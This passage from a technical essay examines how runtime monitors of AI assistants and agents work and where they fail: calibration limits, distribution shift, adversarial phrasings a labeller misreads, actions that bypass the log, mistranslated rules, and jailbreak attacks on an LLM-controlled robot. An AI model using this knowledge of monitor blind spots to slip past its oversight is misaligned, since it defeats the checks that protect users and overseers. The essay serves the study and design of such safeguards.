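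That limit requires the exact ratio, but e-valuator must estimate it from examples. Its main version therefore uses part of the calibration data to estimate the ratio and the rest to choose a threshold with the stronger kind of guarantee. With too few successful runs for the chosen limit, the program never raises an alarm. The minimum comes from the same formula as before, so a 1 per cent limit with 95 per cent confidence again needs 299 successful runs.

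Schirmer and colleagues compared the methods on step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems and on two collections of harmful exchanges. A separate model scored each step. False-alarm rates stayed within the chosen limits, except for the version of e-valuator that used Ville's inequality with an estimated ratio. That version exceeded limits of 5 and 10 per cent on solutions by Mistral-7B, a small model that solved 26 per cent of the problems.

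The paper shows its detection rates mainly in charts. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* gives these approximate figures for a false-alarm limit of 20 per cent:

| Test | Failures caught, CRC Monitor | Failures caught, e-valuator | Share of run before alarm, CRC Monitor | Share of run before alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
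| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

Results vary much less between methods than between tests. On FineHarm, the scoring model had been trained on examples from the same dataset. On Red Teaming, the scores came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and CRC Monitor missed two-thirds of the harmful conversations while keeping to its false-alarm limit. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a monitor can only be as good as its signal. For the mathematics, they also tried replacing the scoring model with the generating model's own word probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false-alarm rate of about 30 per cent, detection fell from over 90 per cent to around 50 per cent.

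Sadhuka and colleagues found a bigger advantage for e-valuator over a single threshold. These are their results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that an agent answers using tools, with a false-alarm limit of 40 per cent:

| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| raw scores, uncalibrated threshold | 60% | 84% |
| single calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| e-valuator | 31% | 78% |

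The single threshold produced less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed, possibly because the scoring model there wrote its probabilities as text. Such scores tend to take only a few values, so a slightly more sensitive threshold might have flagged a large group of runs at once. If so, the method's ranking depends partly on how many distinct values the labeller's scores can take.

Schirmer and colleagues also say e-valuator can't limit missed violations, but Sadhuka and colleagues say in a footnote that a user can swap the two hypotheses and apply the same techniques. The swap seems sound, but it produces a different monitor, which treats every run as a failure until the scores clear it. This monitor would raise an alarm only at the end of a run it had never cleared.

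False-alarm limits of 20 or 40 per cent are far too loose for a firm with rare violations, because almost all its alarms would be false. Good results at these limits may not carry over to stricter ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites PrefixGuard, an agent monitor whose scores ranked dangerous runs well but didn't necessarily give usable first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

### Calibrating a temporal-logic monitor

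A developer can apply conformal risk control to a temporal-logic monitor's verdict as well as to a classifier's score. For the investment rule, suppose the labeller scores r and s separately. The developer can define a single strictness setting that, as it increases, lowers the score needed for r and raises the score needed for s. Adding r labels or removing s labels never hides a violation of this rule, so raising the strictness can only make alarms more common, as conformal risk control requires.

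The firm then calibrates the whole system on conversations with known verdicts, so it doesn't need separate error rates for r and s. The logic inside the monitor stays exact. The method doesn't work directly for rules like SpecGuard's seventh rule, where the same label can cause an alarm or prevent one. For those rules, the firm can fix the settings and then test the verdicts on a fresh sample.

In the closest published work, *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate safety margins from overhead images of a robot crossing a pedestrian path. The monitor subtracts an error allowance, set by conformal prediction, from each estimate. It then evaluates rules in past-time signal temporal logic, a relative of past-time LTL for numerical measurements. The rules contain no negations,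 so lowering an input can never raise the result. If the allowance is large enough to cover the estimation errors, the true margins satisfy any rule that the reduced values satisfy.

Hoxha and colleagues offer this guarantee at two strengths. The weaker one covers a randomly chosen moment in a run, and resembles an error rate per turn. The stronger one covers every moment in the run together, and resembles the bound on whole conversations that the investment firm wants. They tested both on a rule about the space in front of the robot over the last 16 steps. The rule held throughout the test. At 90 per cent confidence, the better of their two monitors confirmed this at 87.4 per cent of steps with the weaker guarantee, but at only 36.5 per cent with the stronger one.

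One of the two monitors estimates the current margins at each step and combines them using the formula, as a labeller does with s and "once s". The other has the model estimate the combined result directly. With the weaker guarantee, the step-by-step monitor needed a smaller allowance than the direct one for a look-back of one step (0.21 against 0.33), but a much larger one for 16 steps (2.25 against 0.56), because it had to cover the worst error over the whole period. With the stronger guarantee, the two monitors confirmed almost the same share of steps.

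For a chat assistant, asking the labeller for "once s" directly might similarly reduce the accumulation of errors, but the labeller would then do the temporal reasoning that the monitor otherwise does exactly. Calibration also needs correct answers. Hoxha and colleagues could compute distances from the simulation's full state, but the firm needs people to judge its conversations.

*CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate mobile apps, applies conformal risk control to single actions. It limits the expected share of actions that are harmful and carried out without review. At a limit of 1 per cent, an agent that takes 50 actions per task could still carry out an average of one harmful action every two tasks. Because the share is measured over all actions, including harmless ones, a safeguard that blocks nothing already meets the limit if fewer than 1 per cent of the agent's proposed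 actions are harmful.

### ProbGuard's predictions

Some monitors predict whether a system will break a rule. Lindemann and colleagues predict the future path of an aircraft or a car, calculate how well that path satisfies a rule, and subtract a margin for prediction error, which they set using conformal prediction. Their guarantee assumes that the calibration runs are independent and come from the same distribution as the run being monitored.

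*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a model of the agent's behaviour instead. It describes each moment with true-or-false facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and counts how often each combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. In one example, the stove came on next in 31 of the 184 moments when it was off and the agent was in the kitchen, so the model gives that change a probability of about 17 per cent. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses it to calculate the chance that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if that chance is below a threshold.

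Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on driving software, which wasn't a language model, using seven scenarios that ended in violations and separate safe runs. With a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard warned of all seven violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.7, it gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but also flagged every safe run.

Without monitoring, an agent based on GPT-4o mini had an unsafe rate of 40.6 per cent on household tasks and completed 59.4 per cent of them. With a threshold of 0.9, warning the agent reduced the unsafe rate to 14.1 per cent and completion to 47.7 per cent. Stopping the agent instead reduced the unsafe rate to 2.6 per cent and completion to 10.4 per cent.

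With enough recorded runs, ProbGuard's estimate of the chance of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true value, with 95 per cent confidence. Wang and colleagues calculate that this takes between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks. For driving it takes 185 to 1,016, under a weaker guarantee that treats changes never seen in the recordings as impossible. They used 30 runs per task or scenario and acknowledge that this is too few, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover the models they tested. The results are still evidence that ProbGuard can be useful.

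Even with enough runs, the bound assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. If the firm described each turn only by r and s, the model would treat a user who had stated a tolerance three turns earlier the same as one who never had. Adding the monitor's stored bit for "once s" would fix that. The bound also assumes that the recorded facts are correct, so labelling errors would need separate treatment. Because the bound limits the error in an estimated probability, it doesn't directly limit false alarms or missed violations.

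### When new conversations differ from the calibration set

The sampling test and the conformal methods both assume that new conversations resemble the old ones, which can stop being true in a live service. A marketing campaign may bring in different users. An update to the assistant may change how it phrases recommendations, and an update to the labeller may change how it reads them. If the firm revises its definition of s, the reviewers' old answers may no longer be correct. Using the monitor can also change the conversations, because users may respond to a blocked message in ways that never occurred in the calibration set.

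Suppose the monitor raises false alarms in 10 per cent of conversations about pensions and in no others. If a tenth of conversations are about pensions, the overall rate is 1 per cent, and the monitor meets its limit. If pensions grow to 40 per cent of conversations, the rate rises to 4 per cent, even though neither the labeller nor the rule has changed.

Pension customers had a 10 per cent rate even before the shift. As Lindemann and colleagues note, conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over all cases, not for each kind of case. The firm could calculate a bound for pension customers alone, but it would need a sample of pension conversations.

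Deliberate attacks are a harder problem because attackers don't choose their words at random. Suppose the labeller misreads a phrasing that occurs in one ordinary conversation in 10,000. A test of 299 conversations has a 97 per cent chance of containing no example of it. The resulting bound may be correct for ordinary users, but an attacker who discovers the phrasing can use it every time. Schirmer and colleagues list weakness against attacks among the limitations a monitor inherits from its source of scores.

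The firm can calibrate on recorded attacks, but the bound then covers only new attacks that resemble a random draw from the same collection. An attacker who learns how the monitor responds can use attacks unlike the recorded ones. No sample of past conversations can support a bound that holds for every input an attacker might choose. Such a bound requires a worst-case argument, which is easier to make for recorded tool calls than for free text.

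### Recalibration and sequential tests

A developer can allow for some change in the mix of conversations. If no kind of conversation becomes more than twice as common as it was in the calibration data, the error rate at most doubles. To keep false alarms below 1 per cent, the developer would then have to show a rate below 0.5 per cent, which takes 598 error-free conversations instead of 299. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) address such shifts for temporal-logic monitors. But someone has to justify the limit. A factor of two may be reasonable for seasonal variation, but an attacker can make a rare phrasing thousands of times more common.

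Another option is to recalibrate after each change. If the assistant's model changed every month, the firm would need to review about 3,600 conversations a year for the false-alarm bound alone. It would also have no valid bound from each update until the next review was finished, unless it tested the new version before releasing it.

Some changes come without notice, so the firm also needs a way to detect them. It can continuously review a random sample of live conversations and apply a sequential test, because repeating an ordinary 95 per cent test every day would eventually produce a warning by chance. To test whether the false-alarm rate has risen above 1 per cent, the firm can keep a running number that starts at 1. For each reviewed compliant conversation, it multiplies the number by 5 if the monitor raised a false alarm and by 0.95/0.99 (about 0.96) if it didn't. If the true rate stays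 at or below 1 per cent, the number has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. The firm can therefore check the number after every review and recalibrate if it reaches 20.

If the false-alarm rate jumps to 5 per cent, this test takes about 90 reviews on average to detect it. With these multipliers, the test may never detect a rise to 2 per cent, and with multipliers chosen for that purpose it would take more than 800 reviews on average. The monitor would keep running above its limit in the meantime.

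Schirmer and colleagues also point to sequential tests that don't need human labels, which could, for example, detect changes in the labeller's scores. These tests would cost less, but they could miss a new phrasing that the labeller misclassifies with high confidence, because its scores might look normal. Random human review can catch that kind of error only if the sample includes a conversation where it occurs. If 100 of 100,000 conversations contain an attack, a random sample of 299 has a 74 per cent chance of including none of them.

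## The argument for a guarantee, premise by premise

A firm that says its assistant follows the investment rule is making a claim about the advice that savers receive. The monitor's verdict is only one step in the argument for that claim, which needs five premises:

1. The trace records everything relevant, in the right order.
2. The labels are right.
3. The formula means what the policy means.
4. The monitor computes the formula correctly.
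5. When the monitor reports a violation, the response comes in time and works.

Labels on free text are never all correct, so the firm can only limit how often labelling errors change a verdict. The monitor's calculation is the only step that can be completely proved correct, and the soundness theorem does this for TRAC.

If each premise fails in a small share of conversations, the argument fails in at most the sum of those shares. Suppose the log is incomplete in 0.2 per cent of conversations, wrong labels change the verdict in 1 per cent, and the response comes too late in 0.3 per cent. The argument then fails in at most 1.5 per cent, however these failures overlap. A proof that the monitor is correct keeps the monitor's share at zero but doesn't reduce the others. A formula that differs from the policy is harder to include in this sum, because it gives the wrong verdict whenever the omitted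 case comes up.

### Actions that never reach the trace

The firm's log could contain every chat message and still miss a recommendation. The assistant might attach a document with a model portfolio, link to a page that names a fund, or trigger a follow-up email. If the recording software stores only the text of the messages, the labeller can't access them, and the monitor reports compliance. Alamdari and colleagues concede that a monitor limited to a system's inputs and outputs can't detect every kind of failure, and that it may be hard to list all the propositions that need labels.

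The log also has to record what the saver saw, which may differ from the finished message. Many chat programs display a reply word by word as the model writes it. If the program withdraws a half-written recommendation and replaces it with a question, a log of finished messages omits the part of the recommendation that the saver saw.

Engineers can test for some of these gaps. If the server numbers each message before sending it, a missing number in the log shows that a message was lost, and the monitor can return "unknown" for that conversation. Numbering doesn't reveal messages sent through an unnumbered channel, such as the follow-up email. To prevent those, someone has to list every way the assistant can reach the saver and close the ones that bypass the log.

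A robot's record of its surroundings can have similar gaps. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks the plans of a robot controlled by a language model. RoboGuard derives its rules from a map of nearby objects that the robot builds as it moves. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no rule about them and let the robot explore. When the robot's sensors detected someone, RoboGuard generated a rule against going to that person and blocked the next plan. If the sensors had missed the person, there would have been no such rule to enforce. The paper lists the need for an accurate, up-to-date map as one of the method's two main limitations.

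### Agents that share no single order of events

Past-time LTL requires all events to form a single sequence. That works for a chat between one user and one assistant, but not for several agents running on different machines. Each agent can track the order of its own events, but it receives information about other agents' events only when a message arrives.

Suppose the investment firm uses one agent to interview savers and another to recommend funds. A saver states a tolerance to the interviewer at 10:00:05. The adviser recommends a fund at 10:00:06, and the interviewer's message about the tolerance reaches the adviser at 10:00:07. In a combined log sorted by time, s comes before r and the rule holds. But the adviser recommended the fund without having received the saver's tolerance, which the rule should prevent.

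*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) replaces the single list with a partial order. One event comes before another if the same agent performed both in that order, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Other pairs have no order. The logic keeps "previous" and "since" for each agent's own history and adds an operator that evaluates a formula at the latest event of another agent that the current agent could know about. In the savings example, no chain connects the saver's statement to the recommendation, so the adviser broke the rule.

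The two orders can also differ in the other direction. In Bollig's main example, one agent tests a software change and another, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The tests pass, and the committer receives the result. A further check then fails, but the committer merges the change before the message about the failure arrives. A monitor with a log sorted by sending time would have blocked the merge. Under Bollig's logic the merge complies, because the committer could not have known about the failure.

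Each verdict is right for a different policy. The first policy forbids merging a change that has failed a test, and the second forbids merging a change when the test results received so far include a failure. The committer can check the second policy by itself when it decides whether to merge. Enforcing the first would require the committer to ask for the current status and wait for the answer, and no further tests could start until the merge was complete.

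To evaluate these formulas, each agent counts the events it knows about on every other agent and sends the counts with its messages. Bollig proves that the value an agent computes this way matches the formula's meaning, and Lean has checked the proof. The proof assumes that every message arrives with the monitoring data its sender attached, and it doesn't cover the last step from the mathematical description to running code.

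### When the formula differs from the policy

Even with a perfect log and perfect labels, a formula can allow what the policy forbids. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that handles a company's security alerts. They describe one as "Human approval before strong action", where strong actions include cutting a computer off from the network. The formula requires only that the agent has *requested* approval. Unless the request tool itself waits for approval, the agent could ask, be refused and cut the computer off anyway.

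Another of their rules requires the agent to isolate the computer on every path through its plan. That suits their test case, where an attacker had probably compromised the machine. But their description of the job also lets the agent conclude that an alert was false, in which case the rule would forbid the right decision.

RoboGuard has a language model write the formulas. Its designers gave it three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. GPT-4o reads these together with the map and writes LTL formulas about particular objects, with a short reason for each. For a doorway, it reasoned that the robot shouldn't block the way and must therefore leave immediately after going there. The formula it wrote was

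always (go to the doorway implies eventually not go to the doorway)

"Eventually" sets no deadline, so the formula doesn't require the robot to leave immediately. The proposition also refers to the command "go to the doorway", not the robot's position, so a robot that went to the doorway and then inspected something from there would comply. Ravichandran and colleagues present this as the better of two outputs. In the other, GPT-4o gave no reasons, banned the doorway altogether and omitted the rule about people.

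RoboGuard's results give a rare estimate of how much bad formulas matter. Once GPT-4o has written them, ordinary model-checking software compares the robot's plan with them and rejects any plan that breaks one. Ravichandran and colleagues state that this step always returns a safe plan "as determined by the safety specifications". If the map is right, an unsafe plan can therefore get through only because a formula was wrong or missing. In a simulated office building, the share of attacks that succeeded depended heavily on how GPT-4o wrote the formulas:

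| How GPT-4o wrote the formulas | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| with step-by-step reasoning | 4.3% |
| with reasoning, more random sampling | 4.3% |
| without reasoning | 12.8% |
| without reasoning, more random sampling | 25.7% |

Across all simulated settings, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of one strong attack from 92.3 to 2.3 per cent and still let every safe task through. When the attacker could see the map and the formulas and adapt to them, 5.2 per cent of attacks succeeded. These are very good results for a guardrail, but the logical guarantee held even in the runs where the robot carried out a harmful plan.

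### Formulas extracted from each request

When the rules come from a user's request, nobody has time to review each formula. CaMeLoT extracts the rules automatically, but its score of 85 out of 97 measures only whether the model listed the right state-changing tools, not whether the formula put them in the right order or under the right condition.

One banking request was to look for suspicious transactions and change the password if there were any. CaMeLoT expressed this in computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic for plans that branch. The formula requires that after the agent looks up the transactions, at least one path through the plan leads to a password change. It doesn't mention suspicion, so a plan that always changed the password would satisfy it, and so would a plan that changed it only when nothing looked suspicious.

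The comparison between templates and formulas that models wrote directly tests even less of the meaning. A formula counted as valid if its syntax was correct and every name in it existed. Of the 473 invalid formulas from GPT-4.1 nano, 419 contained names that didn't exist and 54 had faulty syntax. GPT-4.1 mini's formulas were valid 93.8 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 99.5 per cent. Templates remove the remaining syntax and naming errors, but not errors of meaning.

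Other evidence suggests that translations often have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which language models translated English into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. Only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. PDDL descriptions are often longer than a temporal rule, so translations of a policy like the investment rule may be right more often. Dantas and colleagues attribute the danger of false assurance to translations with correct syntax but the wrong meaning.

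A short rule allows a much more thorough check. With only r and s, each turn has four possible sets of labels, which makes 64 possible sequences of three turns. The investment formula accepts 43 of them and rejects 21. A compliance officer could compare all 64 verdicts with the policy in an afternoon. But these sequences contain only r and s, so checking them can't reveal that the formula ignores withdrawn statements or unsuitable funds. To find such omissions, the officer has to start from the written policy and from real conversations.

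### Policies that LTL can't express

LTL can't express every policy the firm might want. For example, it can't express a rule that at most 1 per cent of each month's recommendations may come too early, for the same reason that it can't express a limit on the monitor's own false-positive rate.

Rates within one conversation are also hard to express in LTL. The rule "at most two of the last 100 replies contain an error" can be expressed in principle, because it forbids a finite number of combinations, but listing every forbidden set of three replies would take 161,700 cases. LTL cannot express "at most 1 per cent of all replies so far contain an error", because checking it requires a count that can grow without limit, and an LTL monitor has a fixed number of states.

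Another example is a policy that savers with the same risk tolerance must get the same advice whatever their sex. Checking it requires comparing conversations. Ordinary code can do the counting or comparing for all of these policies, using the monitor's output. Alamdari and colleagues' general definition of a monitored property allows numbers, such as event frequencies, but their theorem covers only LTL, and they leave fairness to future work.

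Alamdari and colleagues also warn of the "formalism trap", a term from a 2019 paper by Andrew Selbst and four co-authors for a formal definition that fails to capture a social concept in full. Someone has to choose what to monitor, how to formalise it and whose interests to put first. The investment rule presumably exists to protect savers from losses they can't bear, but an assistant that asks about risk and ignores the answer still complies with it. They add that too much confidence in monitoring could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems, and that a monitor can enforce a malicious rule as well as a good one.

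### Checking before, during or after

A correct verdict protects the saver only if someone or something acts on it in time. CaMeLoT checks the agent's plan before the agent has done anything, which is the earliest opportunity to act. It can therefore catch breaches that no runtime monitor can report. For example, a plan that opens an incident ticket and never closes it breaks the rule that every ticket must eventually be closed. CaMeLoT caught this and six other deliberately faulty plans.

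Checking the plan before execution has limits. CaMeLoT builds on CaMeL, a defence against planted instructions that checks each tool call as it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues could fully reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies before execution, because the other six depend on facts that exist only at runtime. A chat assistant usually has no plan to check, since its next message depends on what the user writes.

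The firm can instead hold each message until the monitor has checked it. A saver then never sees a rejected message, but the program can't display replies word by word.

Reading the logs afterwards can't prevent a violation, but it can support a weaker claim, for example that the firm finds early recommendations within a week and contacts the savers concerned. This may be enough for a mistaken refund, which a company can often reverse, but it is less useful if the saver has already bought the fund and lost money. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot, a case Alamdari and colleagues cite as a warning to companies that adopt such systems.

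### Whether the response works

TRAC's interventions reduced violations but didn't prevent them all. Alamdari and colleagues define an intervening monitor as one that doesn't make the predicted outcome worse, so a monitor that changes nothing would qualify. The predictions can also miss real risks. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of breaking a rule in the next few steps, five sampled continuations will all be free of violations 59 per cent of the time. When the program replaces an output, it computes the verdict on the replacement only after adopting it and has no step to undo the change.

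Repeated attempts cause another problem when the labels come from free text. Suppose that in some conversations nine drafts out of ten recommend a fund too early. The labeller misses 5 per cent of these recommendations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless drafts, and all errors are independent. If the program keeps redrafting until a draft passes, 31 per cent of the replies it releases will contain an early recommendation, because most drafts are bad and each new one gives the labeller another chance to miss a recommendation. A 5 per cent miss rate therefore doesn't mean that the monitor stops 95 per cent of violations. Agent-C also tries again after a rejected call, but its labels are exact, so repetition does no harm.

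The firm can avoid this by having the program respond to the first rejected draft with a fixed question, such as "How large a loss could you accept?", instead of requesting another draft. Under the same assumptions, an early recommendation then gets through 4.5 per cent of the time. The firm can check the question's wording in advance, and the saver's answer may supply the missing s. The program should send the same question if the labeller crashes or takes too long.

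Preventing individual violations also doesn't ensure that the task goes well. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which a system blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". The finding comes from a single study, and Agent-C did far better on the same benchmark, so how much blocking reduces task success probably depends on which routes the rules cover and what the agent can do after a block.

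### Who calls it a guarantee

Researchers broadly agree that a monitor is only as reliable as its inputs, but they use the word "guarantee" differently. Ravichandran and colleagues write that RoboGuard "still admits a guarantee on safety", provided that the generated formulas match the designer's understanding of safety. Every engineering guarantee has conditions, which supports this usage. A bridge's load limit, for example, assumes that the steel meets its specification. But a steelmaker can test a batch against a fixed standard, while GPT-4o writes new formulas whenever the map changes, and nobody checks them before the robot moves.

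In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando confines the guarantee to the formal part. Language models may propose rules or predict what will happen next, but "monitor synthesis and enforcement must remain formal". If a prediction is unreliable, the monitor discards it and checks only the events that have occurred. This works well for predictions but not for labels, because without a remark's label the monitor has no other way to evaluate the remark. Ferrando also writes that monitoring ensures a model's observable behaviour complies with safety constraints. That is true of a tool call that software can read exactly, but not of a recommendation in a paragraph of text. For certification, he suggests combining formal monitors with statistical measures of confidence, which would suit the investment assistant better.

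Dantas and colleagues are stricter still, concluding that no system yet gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues object that guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, are probabilistic and so can't provide deterministic guarantees. The same objection applies to any temporal-logic monitor that gets its labels from such a model.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) is the most ambitious proposal. It calls for a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. A conversation monitor falls well short of this. It has a specification and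 an exact way to check it, but no model of how savers will respond to advice, and its verdict covers only the conversation so far.

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such proofs can't give strong guarantees about the physical world, because a proof is about symbols and nobody can model or measure the world in enough detail for the symbols to match it. Dalrymple and colleagues' approach allows a partial reply, because its model can be cautious rather than exact. If the model includes every outcome that could occur, along with some that couldn't, a proof that covers all of them also covers the real one. But showing that the model is cautious enough takes evidence from the world, not a proof.

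Labelling the remark "I'm not much of a gambler" as "unknown" is a small example of a cautious model, and it too needs evidence that the labeller recognises doubtful remarks. The critics are therefore right that the final link in the argument is always empirical, but the proof is still worth keeping, with the evidence stated alongside it.

### An assurance case for the investment assistant

An assurance case is a standard way to set out an argument for a guarantee. It starts with a claim about a system in a stated setting and breaks that claim into smaller ones. An argument connects the smaller claims to the main claim, and evidence supports each one. A good case also states what would defeat each claim, so a reviewer knows what to look for.

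Ferrando names ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software among the standards that demand structured evidence of safety, but says that certification does not yet accept evidence from runtime monitors. In their survey of fact-checking, Kekatos and colleagues say that nobody can check whether a system is correct without first defining "correct". They also want each verdict to come with a "warrant" that a second party can check independently.

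For the investment assistant, the five premises become the smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The log contains everything the assistant sends, in order | review of the code; message numbers with no gaps | a channel that bypasses the log |
| The labels follow the written definitions | human review of a random sample | a phrasing that the labeller misreads |
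| The formula matches the policy | a compliance officer's review of the 64 short sequences and of real conversations | a complaint that the policy upholds and the formula doesn't |
| The monitor computes the formula | the proof about the stored bit; tests of the code | a programming error |
| No message goes out before its check | tests with crashed and slow labellers | a message that reaches a saver unchecked |

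The firm also needs to estimate how often the monitored service fails. Testing the monitor directly would mean reading too many conversations to find enough violations, so reviewing what savers received is less work. If reviewers read 2,995 random conversations from the monitored service and find no early recommendation, the firm can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 contains one. At two minutes per conversation, the review takes about 100 hours.

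This review covers errors in the labels, the calculation and the response, because the reviewers check only the result. If they apply the written policy instead of the formula, it also covers errors in translating the policy into the formula. The firm still needs the monitor, because it would probably fail the review without it. If there is one early recommendation in every 1,000 conversations, the chance of finding none in the sample is only 5 per cent. A monitor that stops 90 per cent of them raises that chance to 74 per cent.

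The finished claim could then read as follows:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | English text chats between savers and version 7 of the assistant, which can't send links, attachments or emails. Savers who try to defeat the monitor are outside the scope. |
| Label definitions | Version 3. A message counts as r if it advises the saver to buy, sell or keep a named investment. It counts as s if the saver gives a maximum loss or chooses a named risk level. The head of compliance decides doubtful cases. |
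| Exact claim | In every chat, the program releases a draft with the label r only if that chat already contains the label s. |
| Error bound | Fewer than one chat in 1,000 contains a recommendation before the saver has stated a tolerance for risk. |
| Confidence | 95 per cent, from 2,995 random chats in which reviewers found no such recommendation. |
| Expiry | After 90 days. Sooner if the firm changes the assistant, the labeller, the definitions or the policy, if the share of chats about pensions doubles, or if continuing random reviews show that the rate has risen. |

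The 95 per cent confidence level accounts only for chance in which chats were sampled. If the reviewers overlook half of all early recommendations, the same clean result supports a limit of two in 1,000 rather than one. The firm can estimate how many they overlook by mixing known examples into the chats they read. Even with perfect reviewers, a service with 100,000 chats a month could produce nearly 100 early recommendations in that time and still meet the limit of one in 1,000.

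The exact claim, that the program releases no r without an earlier s, still holds when the firm installs version 8 of the assistant, because the proof doesn't depend on which model writes the drafts. But version 8 may phrase its recommendations in ways that the labeller misses, so the firm can't rely on the error bound again until it has reviewed another 2,995 chats.
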